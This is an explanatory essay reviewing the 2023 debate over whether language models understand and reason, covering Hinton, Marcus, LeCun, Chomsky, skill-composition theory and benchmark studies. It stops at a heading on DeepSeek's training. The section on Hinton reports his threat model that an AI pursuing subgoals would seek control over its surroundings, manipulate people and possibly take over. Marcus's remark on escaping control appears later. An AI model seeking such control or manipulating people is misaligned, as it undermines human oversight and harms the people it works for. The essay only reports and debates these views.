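# How the 2023 claims that language models understand and reason have held up

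## What was claimed in 2023, and why did it cause alarm?

A language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples. It predicts the next piece of a text and writes by repeating that prediction. The public came to know such models through ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Over the rest of that year, career researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagreed in public about what these systems were doing. Some, the British-Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton above all, said that the models already understood what they read and could reason, and gave this as a reason for alarm. Others said that the models only recombined text they had seen, and that people were mistaking fluency for thought. The disagreement was partly over the meaning of words like "understand", but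 much of it was over facts that experiments can settle.

### How a language model works

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The trophy will not fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too", a good model assigns most of the probability to "small".

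The model gets this ability mainly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The network predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to give the tokens that really came next a higher probability. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about suitcases into the program. Hinton made this point in a television interview in October 2023, which CBS News published as *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). He said that engineers design the learning procedure, which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution", and do not really know how the resulting networks do what they do. That is one reason why experts could disagree about the same model.

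After pretraining, a language model is called a base model. It can continue a text but is not yet good at answering requests, so companies train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, such as a high rating from a human judge. The finished model writes by picking a probable token, adding it to the text, and running again on the longer text. A long answer written this way probably matches no single document in the training data, even if many of its phrases appear there.

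A model can hold facts in its weights and in its context. The weights hold traces of whatever the training text repeated often enough during pretraining, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including what it has written so far in the same answer. If a user pastes in a company handbook, its holiday rules are only in the context, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change the weights.

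The model can also use its context as scratch paper. The network does roughly the same limited amount of computation for each token, so if it has to give the product of 17 and 24 at once, it has only that much computation to work it out. If it first writes that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68, it can use both results from its context when it adds them. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. In 2023 users often got one by asking the model to work step by step.

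Both sides accepted most of this description. In *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are 'marvels of machine learning'*, Bove (2023) gave Fortune readers a common version of it: the program predicts which next word would make the most sense, but cannot tell whether what it has just written is true. The two sides disagreed about what a network must have inside it to make that prediction well.

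### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton's opinion carried unusual weight. In 2012 he and two students built a neural network that taught itself to recognise objects in photographs, which helped to start the modern boom in the field. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. At the start of May 2023, as Metz (2023) reported in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, he announced that he had resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He had long thought that language models were powerful but inferior to the way people handle language. His view changed in 2022, when Google and OpenAI built systems using much larger amounts of data. He now thought that what goes on in these systems may be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

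He explained his reasons in interviews that week. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the network behind ChatGPT had between half a trillion and a trillion. Yet he said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, which suggested to him that its learning procedure might be better than the brain's. He also pointed out that a trained model picks up new things quickly, which answered the old complaint that networks need far more examples than people do (Hamilton, 2023, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*). Many copies of a digital model can also run on different machines and share what they learn almost at once, whereas a physicist has to teach quantum mechanics to pass it on.

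He was less definite about how intelligent the models already were. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views and that the models were very close to being more intelligent than people. He told the BBC that they were not more intelligent than people "as far as I can tell", but soon might be. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* quotes the BBC remark.

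Two days after the resignation story, Hinton explained why more intelligent models could be dangerous, at a conference that Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said that models like GPT-4 were starting to do commonsense reasoning. Models lack people's built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, but he expected that someone would sooner or later give them the ability to set subgoals, which are smaller aims that help achieve an aim a person has set. He thought such a system would soon work out that control over its surroundings is "a very good subgoal", since more control makes other aims easier to reach. The argument requires a machine that is good at working out what would help, even if it hates no one. Hinton added that a much more intelligent machine would be very good at manipulating people, having learned from every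 novel and from Machiavelli, so it could get people to act for it.

Hinton's warning had more effect because it followed two others. After the release of GPT-4, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of new systems, and 19 current and former leaders of an academic society for AI had published their own warning. Hinton signed neither letter, and said he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies while he still worked at Google. He based his worry on the speed of progress. He told Metz to take the difference between AI five years earlier and AI in 2023 and "propagate it forwards".

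In June, Hinton and Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who had publicly opposed the pause, discussed whether language models understand. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* reports the conversation. Hinton argued that people who call language models "just statistics" are thinking of a program that counts which words occur together. A neural network, he said, turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers that captures many features of its meaning (for "cat", everything that makes a cat resemble other things), and predicts the next word from how these features interact. He said this process "involves understanding", and he thought that brains do something similar. He also wanted researchers to agree among themselves on the matter, because otherwise politicians would pick whichever expert suited them.

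Ng agreed with him that the models understand, but wrote in *Does AI Understand the World?* that the question was partly philosophical, because no accepted scientific test separates a system that understands from one that appears to. An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues persuaded him. They had trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then found a representation of the current board inside it. But Ng did not share the alarm. In a conversation about the pause letter that same year, he had called it implausible, for decades or longer, that an AI would outwit the billions of people who did not want it to harm them.

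Hinton made his best-known statement on 8 October 2023, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He told the interviewer, Scott Pelley, that people dismiss language models by saying that they only predict the next word. He agreed that they do, but argued that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences", and that more accurate prediction takes more intelligence. This is the prediction argument, and the suitcase sentence shows its appeal. It is hard to see how anything could reliably put "small" there, and "big" when the sentence ends with the trophy instead, without some grasp of what fits into what.

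To support his claim, Hinton typed a riddle of his own into GPT-4. Every room in his house is white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He wants all the rooms to be white in two years, so what should he do? The answer depends on seeing that the yellow rooms will fade in time without any work, while the blue rooms will not change by themselves. GPT-4 replied that he should repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones. It added that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources, and that their colour might be off once the yellow faded. Hinton responded to this last warning with "I didn't even think of that!", but the warning makes doubtful sense, because a fresh coat of white would cover the yellow whether it faded or not.

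The riddle is weak evidence because it is one question, chosen by Hinton, and CBS broadcast only one answer. It does show a model using facts that appeared only in its context to solve a puzzle that probably nobody had worded quite that way before, which a search for a matching sentence would not do. Pelley presented it as a test of reasoning and planning. Asked whether GPT-4 understood, Hinton said that it "definitely" did. He said that in five years it "may well be able to reason better than us". CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence* describes his view of the 2023 models more precisely, saying that they could understand and reason, though not as well as people.

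At the end of the interview, Hinton said, "These things do understand," and that because they understand, people needed to think hard about what would happen next. He said that machines might take over, but not that they would. Less than three weeks later, in a lecture in Toronto on 27 October, he said, "My guess is that they will take over," according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023). He added that he hoped he was wrong.

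### Others who thought something new had happened

Other researchers made similar claims, some of them before Hinton. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long study of an early version of GPT-4. Artificial general intelligence means, loosely, a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities. Bubeck and colleagues gave the model new and difficult tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that one could reasonably view it as an early, still incomplete version of such a machine. OpenAI had not published what text GPT-4 had learned from, so outsiders could not check how new the tasks were. Bubeck and colleagues also reported a weakness that most headlines left out. GPT-4 did badly on writing tasks that require knowing the end before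 starting, which they attributed to the way it produces one token after another with no chance to go back. Their view of its planning ability was therefore closer to the sceptics' than to Hinton's.

Douglas Hofstadter's alarm surprised people more, because he had been a sharp critic of language models for years. He is a cognitive scientist and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a celebrated book about minds and self-reference. By the summer of 2023 he was saying that his beliefs were collapsing and that the whole human race was about to be "eclipsed and left in the dust". Part of him thought this would take five years and part of him twenty, while another part had no idea. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) records one reason. He had never believed that deep thinking could come out of a network that passes signals only from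 input to output, and he now called that belief naive. He had also long held that thinking is largely a matter of finding the essence of a situation by analogy, and he now saw the models doing this all the time.

In July Hofstadter published an essay in The Atlantic against trusting GPT-4. A reader had sent him a text in which the model, writing as Hofstadter, explained why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called the text "a travesty from top to bottom". In a passage that *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) reproduces, he called the models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery. He argued that it would be a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities about the world, and that if enough people did so, it would undermine truth itself. The two positions are less at odds than they seem, because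 he feared what the models would soon become and distrusted what they wrote now. They also show that a person could be impressed by the thinking in these systems and still find their statements about plain facts worthless.

Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, took a middle position. In 2023 he thought that models still lacked slow, deliberate reasoning but that researchers might soon supply it.

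### The case against

The skeptics' best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot", is older than ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in 2021 by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, argued that a language model stitches together sequences of words from its training text according to how probably they go together, without any reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Readers supply the meaning themselves, much as people can hear a remark in what a parrot repeats. If that is right, a model that predicts better will be more convincing but no closer to understanding.

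The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the phrase against Hinton in October 2023, in a reply he wrote into the *60 Minutes* transcript as if he had been in the studio. Downes, in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, reproduces the reply and argues with it line by line. Marcus rejected the prediction argument. With a big enough database, he wrote, you can do "a half decent job" of predicting the next word by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came next, and nobody would say that this takes understanding. He granted that language models do more than look things up. The two men were partly arguing about different things, since Hinton's claim was about very accurate prediction and Marcus's was about passable prediction.

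Marcus's list of blunders was stronger evidence. Models had stated that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks. They had learned who Tom Cruise's mother was but could not work out who her son was. They had also invented a vote in the American Congress. Marcus defined intelligence as the ability to reason flexibly and reliably about unfamiliar things, and he accused Hinton and Pelley of confirmation bias for showing one success and none of the published failures. Downes answered that people make mistakes too, and that a cat understands a good deal without reasoning much, so a list of errors settles nothing until the two sides agree what "understand" means. That is partly fair, but the errors about the feathers and the son are more than slips, because anyone who understands that two pounds is more than one knows which load is heavier, and anyone who understands that a woman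 is Tom Cruise's mother knows that he is her son.

Marcus nevertheless agreed with Hinton that the models could manipulate people, and thought they could do so without understanding Machiavelli if they "parrot the right bits of text". He wrote that they might escape control because they were cleverer than people, or simply because they did not know what they were doing.

LeCun, Hinton's fellow prizewinner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, also disagreed about the danger. In his talk with Ng about the pause letter (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*), he said that people mistake fluency for intelligence, and that the models had "a very superficial understanding of reality" because they learned almost entirely from text. This still credits them with some understanding, which the parrot picture does not. He noted that a model trains on about a trillion words, which would take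 a person reading eight hours a day some 22,000 years, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Hinton and LeCun were both struck by how differently machines and people learn, but drew opposite conclusions from it. In June, Business Insider reported LeCun as saying that AI was not yet even as intelligent as a dog, and that the fear of a takeover was "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that the wish to dominate comes from being a social species, and that engineers need not build it into a machine. He had no doubt that machines would surpass people within a few decades, but he expected those machines to have a different design.

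He gave a mathematical reason for doubting the present design in a lecture at MIT in July, which *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on the talk, summarises. Suppose that each token a model writes has a probability *e* of being a mistake that takes the answer off course. Then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

P(n) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each token, an answer of 100 tokens will be free of errors about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1 per cent of the time. If this holds, long chains of reasoning are hopeless for a language model, and more training only delays the failure. The calculation assumes that the error rate is the same at every step and that a model never recovers from a mistake. The argument therefore depends on whether models can learn to detect and correct their errors.

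The most sweeping denial that language models understand came from linguistics. On 8 March 2023 the New York Times published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), an essay by Noam Chomsky, the most influential linguist of the past century, with a fellow linguist and an AI researcher. It distinguishes predicting that "the apple will fall if I open my hand" from explaining the fall, which includes saying that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. Explaining requires ruling things out, and they argued that a language model cannot do this because it learns possible and impossible languages with equal ease, and can learn that the earth is flat as well as that it is round. They held that a child can build a whole grammar from very little speech because its inborn endowment limits what it will consider. They concluded that real understanding "cannot" come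 as long as programs of this type dominate the field.

Their example was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which English speakers understand to mean that other people cannot talk to John. They suggested that a machine that reasons by resemblance may well take it to mean that John will not talk to others, just as "John ate" means that John ate something. They printed a long exchange with ChatGPT about the morality of altering the climate of Mars, to show that it refused to take a position, but they printed no test of this sentence. They had deduced from theory what such a machine must get wrong, and anyone with access to a model could test the claim.

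### Claims that later evidence can test

Six of the claims of 2023 are definite enough for experiments, or simply time, to bear on them. Hinton and those who shared his alarm held that:

- A system has to understand sentences in order to predict the next word accurately (the prediction argument).
- GPT-4 already understood what it read, and could reason and plan, though less well than people.
- By about October 2028 language models may well reason better than people (the five-year forecast).
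- Understanding is what makes the models dangerous.

Their opponents held that:

- Language models only recombine what they have seen. If so, they should fail when a familiar problem changes in a way that its usual wording does not cover.
- This kind of system cannot come to reason or plan, however much text it learns from. Chomsky and his co-authors said this of understanding in general, and LeCun of long answers in particular.

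## What would show that a language model understands?

Most of the 2023 claims depend on the meaning of "understand", which the people who made them rarely defined. Hinton thought one good answer to a riddle was worth showing on television as evidence of understanding, and Marcus thought a handful of blunders were evidence against it. Both made assumptions about what counts as evidence.

### What people meant by the word

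Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, cited a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly. It asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. The usual argument against was that a model trained on text learns the form of language but not what the language is about, so a model with no body can use the word "tickle" correctly without understanding what it means.

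Mitchell and Krakauer admitted that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition. They proposed that it rests on concepts, meaning mental models of things, situations and events that include what causes what. Someone with such a model can predict what will happen in a new situation, explain why, and work out what would have happened if things had been different. Chomsky and his co-authors asked for much the same abilities in their example of a falling apple. Mitchell and Krakauer thought the language models of the time lacked these abilities, apart from "limited sparks" in the largest.

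They left three questions open. Is it a confusion to speak of understanding in a system that only relates words to other words? If it isn't, do the models build something like human concepts from text? If they don't, could a vast number of correlations still do everything that human understanding does, and would it then still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts?

Experiments can do little to settle the first of these. If someone holds that only a creature with a body can understand, no test score will change their mind, because the dispute is about what the word "understand" means. The other two are about what models can do and how they do it. A workable definition for these is that a model understands a concept to the extent that it uses the concept correctly in new cases, through something inside it that plays the role the concept plays for a person. On this definition, understanding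 comes in degrees, and a model can understand one concept but not another.

### Right answers, unfamiliar cases and internal mechanisms

Companies most often cite right answers as evidence, usually as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. A good score is hard to interpret because a model can often get it without the ability the test is named after. Mitchell and Krakauer gave the example of BERT, an early language model that came close to human scores on a test about arguments. In one item, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose which statement fit the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. Researchers found that words like "not" in the statements helped give the answers away. When they rewrote the test to remove this clue, BERT did little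 better than guessing.

A model could use a similar trick on the suitcase sentence, which resembles a family of test sentences that goes back to the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a 2024 article for Science News, Ananya explains how a model can get such sentences right for the wrong reason. In one example, a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A reader knows that people repair roofs and remove fallen trees. A model might choose the roof only because texts mention roof repairs more often than tree repairs. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for this by turning such sentences into nonsense that no person could answer. RoBERTa, a model that had scored above 80 per cent on the originals in some tests, still picked the "right" answer at least 60 per cent of the time, where guessing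 would give 50. Some of its score, though perhaps not all, therefore came from word associations. Another problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known benchmarks.

A model that correctly solves problems unlike anything in its training data must have something more general than stored answers, though its success doesn't show what. Researchers get such problems by writing new ones, altering known ones, or combining elements at random. They can rarely be sure how new a problem is, because companies keep their training data secret. Failure is ambiguous, since a change that makes a problem unfamiliar may also make it harder.

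Researchers have to look inside a model's network to find out how it gets its answers, as Kenneth Li and colleagues did when they found a representation of the board inside their Othello model. The evidence is stronger if altering the representation changes the output to match, because that shows the model uses it. Only this kind of evidence bears directly on whether a model has a concept or just a very good shortcut. It is also the hardest kind to get, and finding the mechanism for one concept in one model tells researchers little about other concepts or models.

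### What predicting the next word rewards

Hinton's prediction argument skips all of this. He reasoned from the way the models learn: if accurate prediction needs understanding, then training for accurate prediction must produce it. Whether that works depends on what training measures. During pretraining, the model's penalty at each place is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. The training loss is the average penalty over all *n* tokens:

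L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

A model's loss is zero if it was certain of the right token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses one of Winograd's sentences, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," to show why lowering a model's prediction loss rewards understanding. Grammar allows "they" to be either group, but a person who knows what councils and demonstrations are like has no doubt. If the next sentence asks who feared violence and the model gives each group equal probability, its loss on the answer is 0.69, while a person's would be zero. Real text seldom asks such questions outright, but what comes next often depends on the answer.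 A model that cannot work out what pronouns refer to will therefore have a slightly higher loss in many places, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Some of the penalty is unavoidable, because a human writer could have chosen other words. For a family of models named Chinchilla, researchers fitted the loss on new text with the formula

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the unavoidable part. Going from 100 billion training tokens to a trillion cuts the last term from about 0.34 to about 0.18. If the model is large enough for the middle term to be negligible, the total falls by only 8 per cent, while the avoidable part nearly halves. Arora and Goyal argued that misunderstandings sit in the avoidable part, so a barely visible improvement in the average can go with a large change in what a model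 can do.

But a model can have a low average loss without understanding a particular sentence at all. If a pronoun like the councilmen's "they" turns up once in a thousand tokens, settling it correctly every time lowers the loss by 0.0007. Memorization lowers the loss too, often more easily. A model that has memorized a 50-token passage, such as a licence notice or the opening of a famous speech, saves roughly 95 in total penalties whenever the passage appears, as much as it would save by getting about 140 such pronouns right. Memorization also helps on new text, because new documents are full of quotations, stock phrases and well-known facts. It isn't enough on its own, since most sentences are new, so lower loss is still good evidence that a model has learned more of what makes text predictable, some of which is understanding. Hinton's conclusion would be safest for a model with no avoidable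 loss left, and no model has reached that point.

The statistician Andrew Gelman thought Hinton was wrong about people, whose fluent talk often involves less understanding than Hinton supposed. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (Gelman, 2023) quotes a version of the argument in which Hinton says that understanding is "the only way" to be really good at predicting the next word. Gelman replied that he does a lot of useful autocompletion himself. When someone describes a problem in a research meeting, it reminds him of another one and he says so, often helpfully and with only a shallow grasp of the question. At some point he has to stop and think hard, and that feels to him like a different activity.

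Gelman said he was not arguing that a machine could never think. His objection works well against inferring careful reasoning from fluent text. It is weaker against a model that predicts everything well, because people also write down the results of their hard thinking, and a predictor that only free-associates would do badly on those passages. His colleague Bob Carpenter replied in the comments that even in ordinary dialogue, a system must keep track of who did what to whom to use pronouns sensibly, and that people usually call this record a model of the world. He also mentioned the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that practice turns slow chains of reasoning into quick associations, which would make the two less distinct than they feel.

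### Can a model that only repeats combine skills?

The prediction argument is informal. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind gave a mathematical version of it, meant to challenge the "stochastic parrot" picture in particular.

"A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models" treats language as a very large collection of texts, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding each text takes several skills, such as following a pronoun, seeing what "because" implies, or knowing what a permit is. The paper uses a diagram with texts on one side, skills on the other, and a line from each text to every skill it needs. It assumes that the skills in a text are a random draw from the full list, and that multiple-choice questions about the text can measure whether a model has understood it.

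If a model fails on only a small share of the texts, it must be competent at most skills, because each text needs several. A model that entirely lacked a tenth of the skills would fail on 57 per cent of the texts if every text needed eight (1 − 0.9⁸). Arora and Goyal prove guarantees of this kind, for example that for at least 80 per cent of skills, the model fails on at most 16 per cent of the texts that need the skill. These guarantees hold whichever texts the model fails on.

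The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. Making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable loss, and Arora and Goyal show that this makes the model as good at pairs of skills as it previously was at single ones. Each further tenfold increase doubles the number of skills again, to four and then eight. In their example, a model is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens, so one trained on 10 trillion (10¹³) should be good at most sets of eight. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10²⁷ such sets. A training text of 10¹³ tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so a model that handles most of them must be doing something other than repeating what it has seen.

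The counting is beyond dispute. The step before it, that the model handles most combinations, depends on several assumptions. One is that the fitted formulas for loss still hold as models grow. Another is that failures of comprehension closely track the avoidable loss, which is a more exact form of the prediction argument. If memory and shallow association can reduce the loss without reducing the misunderstandings, the proof gives weaker support for that step. The assumption that skills are mixed at random is also doubtful, since in real writing legal reasoning appears with legal vocabulary far more often than with sewing. Arora and Goyal said themselves that their guarantee covers only text of the same kind as the training data, and that a model may never learn some skills and may misapply others.

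Unlike most arguments about understanding, this one led to an experiment, which Arora and Goyal ran with Yu, Kaur and other colleagues (*Skill-Mix*, 2023). They listed 101 language and reasoning skills and 100 fairly rare topics, picked a topic and several skills at random, and asked a model for a few sentences that showed all the skills at once. Asked to combine self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics in a passage about duelling, GPT-4 wrote about a duellist whose victory was as certain as an object's fall to the ground, and who could lose only because of uneven terrain. The table gives the share of combinations for which a model earned full marks on at least one of three attempts, as marked by GPT-4.

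| Skills to combine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

On a stricter version of the test, which dropped the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name, GPT-4 succeeded 12 per cent of the time with five skills and 8 per cent with six. Yu and colleagues then estimated that at most 7 per cent of the five-skill combinations, and at most 0.1 per cent of the six-skill ones, should appear in a large public collection of training text. By that estimate, more than a third of GPT-4's successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, must have been new to it. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently of one another, which the group could check only for pairs, and GPT-4's training data were secret. Another weakness is that GPT-4 marked its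 own work. Human markers disagreed with one another by more than GPT-4 differed from their average, but that reflects the looseness of the task as much as the quality of GPT-4's marking.

In Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*, Hinton called this the most rigorous method he had seen for showing that GPT-4 was much more than a stochastic parrot. It is a good reply to the strict form of the parrot claim, that a model only stitches together sequences it has seen. But it is not evidence that the model grasps what is true, as Arora said in the same article. He said the work was about originality, and that a model writing something nobody has ever written "has to hallucinate", or make things up.

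Novelty alone cannot be the test of understanding, as an example from Marcus's *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* shows. The early 2024 piece replied to Hinton's remarks, not to the theory. ChatGPT had stated that Marcus owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He owned no such chicken, but he found that an illustrator named Gary Oswalt had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and he guessed that the model had jumbled the two. The sentence about the chicken was certainly a new combination, but nobody would take it as a sign of understanding.

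Marcus also argued that memory is an important issue. Hinton had said that the models store weights, not text. Marcus answered that a network can rebuild text from its weights, and pointed to the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, which listed a hundred cases of ChatGPT reproducing long stretches of articles. He argued that good performance shows good approximation, and that the understanding behind it is "at best superficial". He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had earlier set a much higher standard, "deep understanding", which requires a system to represent time, space, causes and people, and to reason with them. That is close to Mitchell and Krakauer's definition, and nothing in Arora and Goyal's theory shows that a model meets it. But Marcus's phrase still allows that models may have some understanding, and he leaves open how far the approximation reaches.

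### One riddle right and one riddle wrong

In October 2023 GPT-4 solved Hinton's riddle about painting a house. In a second CBS interview, in May 2025, he asked it how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each of them has two sisters. GPT-4 answered two, but the correct answer is one, because the brothers' two sisters are Sally and one other girl. Hinton said he was surprised that it "still screws up on that", called it an expert at everything but not a very good one, and guessed that the next version, GPT-5, would get it right. According to Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI's GPT-4 chatbot* (2025), users soon reported that two newer models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, already answered correctly.

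The same article gives the answer as "one, Sally herself". The number is right, but the reasoning is wrong because Sally is not her own sister. A marker who checked only the number would give the answer full credit.

One success refutes the claim that a model can never do something, provided that the answer was not in its training data, but it does not show that the model can do it reliably. One failure refutes the claim that it always can. GPT-4's mistake shows that in 2025 it did not dependably keep track of a family of about five people, which counts against the claim that it "definitely" understands. The mistake does not show that GPT-4 had no concept of a sister, since people get this riddle wrong too. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer differently the next time. Users' reports of correct answers from newer models are also inconclusive,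 because a model may have worked out the family, learned the riddle, or been lucky. A model choosing at random between "one" and "two" would get a single riddle right half the time, but all ten of ten such riddles only about once in a thousand tries. The useful studies therefore test each concept with many questions in different forms.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, did this for 32 concepts. They began with why exams work for people. Any reading of a concept sorts everything one might say about it, such as all possible examples of a haiku, into right and wrong, and only one reading is correct. People can misread a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, and asking them for a definition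 will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly without the correct reading, and exams can be short because they are made of keystones.

Language models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it correctly answers questions that would show understanding in a person but still applies the concept wrongly elsewhere. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

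Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether an example fits the concept, to produce an example under set conditions, and to edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting. The models got 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks wrong. They misjudged about 27 per cent of the examples, a figure calculated from the reported rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than a coin toss.

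A second experiment tested whether the models had a consistent wrong idea of a concept or no settled idea. Each model produced an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept, then judged its own answer in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. Two reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought ending in correct answers, did so far less often, with OpenAI's o3-mini at about 1.5 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 at about 2 per cent. But DeepSeek-R1 got 52 per cent of the editing tasks wrong, one of the two worst results. At least in that early model, reasoning training went with consistency more than with correct use of concepts.

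In a third test, the models answered questions from a general-knowledge benchmark, wrote and answered related questions of their own, and then marked those answers. About 31 per cent of the marks conflicted with the model's own answers. Mancoridis and colleagues treat every such conflict as a misunderstanding by the model, either in writing the answer or in marking it. They call the figure a lower bound because it leaves out wrong answers that the model marks as right. The standard is severe, since a careless slip counts the same as a missing concept.

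The study also did not measure how often people who can define these concepts misapply them. Instead, it presents examples of errors as ones that no such person would make. The rhyme example is convincing, but careful people disagree about whether a stranger's Reddit post shows a particular bias. Rhyme and syllables are also awkward for a system that reads tokens and never hears sounds. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates do not carry over to those of late 2026. Still, gaps this large are hard to explain by marking alone, and they are what one would expect from the training loss. Definitions of a sonnet or a Nash equilibrium appear repeatedly in nearly the same words, so a model can memorize them, but it has to work out a new example. A good definition was much weaker evidence that these models could use a concept than it is for people, so a high score on an exam written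 for people is weaker evidence of understanding than Hinton's side took it to be in 2023.

Mitchell still thinks that tests made for people can mislead when used on machines. In an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she described AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means, and said that science still lacks adequate methods for measuring it. This develops a suggestion at the end of her 2023 paper with Krakauer, that the field may have created new modes of understanding. Riley (2026) reports in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* that Mitchell now has mixed feelings about one test she used to like.

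She proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because they also can't rely on what their subjects say about themselves. She offers six principles for doing so, and a warning from the early 1900s about a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The horse, Clever Hans, tapped out answers with his hoof, and his owner sincerely believed that he could calculate. But when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans could no longer answer correctly. He had been watching for the small movements that people made when he reached the right number.

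## What did models trained to reason turn out to be able to do?

In 2026, after companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, language models began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. The horse Clever Hans would have failed this kind of test, because he could answer only when someone in front of him knew the answer.

OpenAI showed the first well-known reasoning-trained model, o1, in September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, included results on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students with fifteen problems whose answers are whole numbers. On average, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, while GPT-4o, the company's main model until then, solved 12 per cent. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, and it showed users only a summary of what the model wrote before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese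 company DeepSeek published a paper fully describing how it trained a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, and released the model for anyone to download. Nature published a version of the paper that September.

### How DeepSeek trained its model

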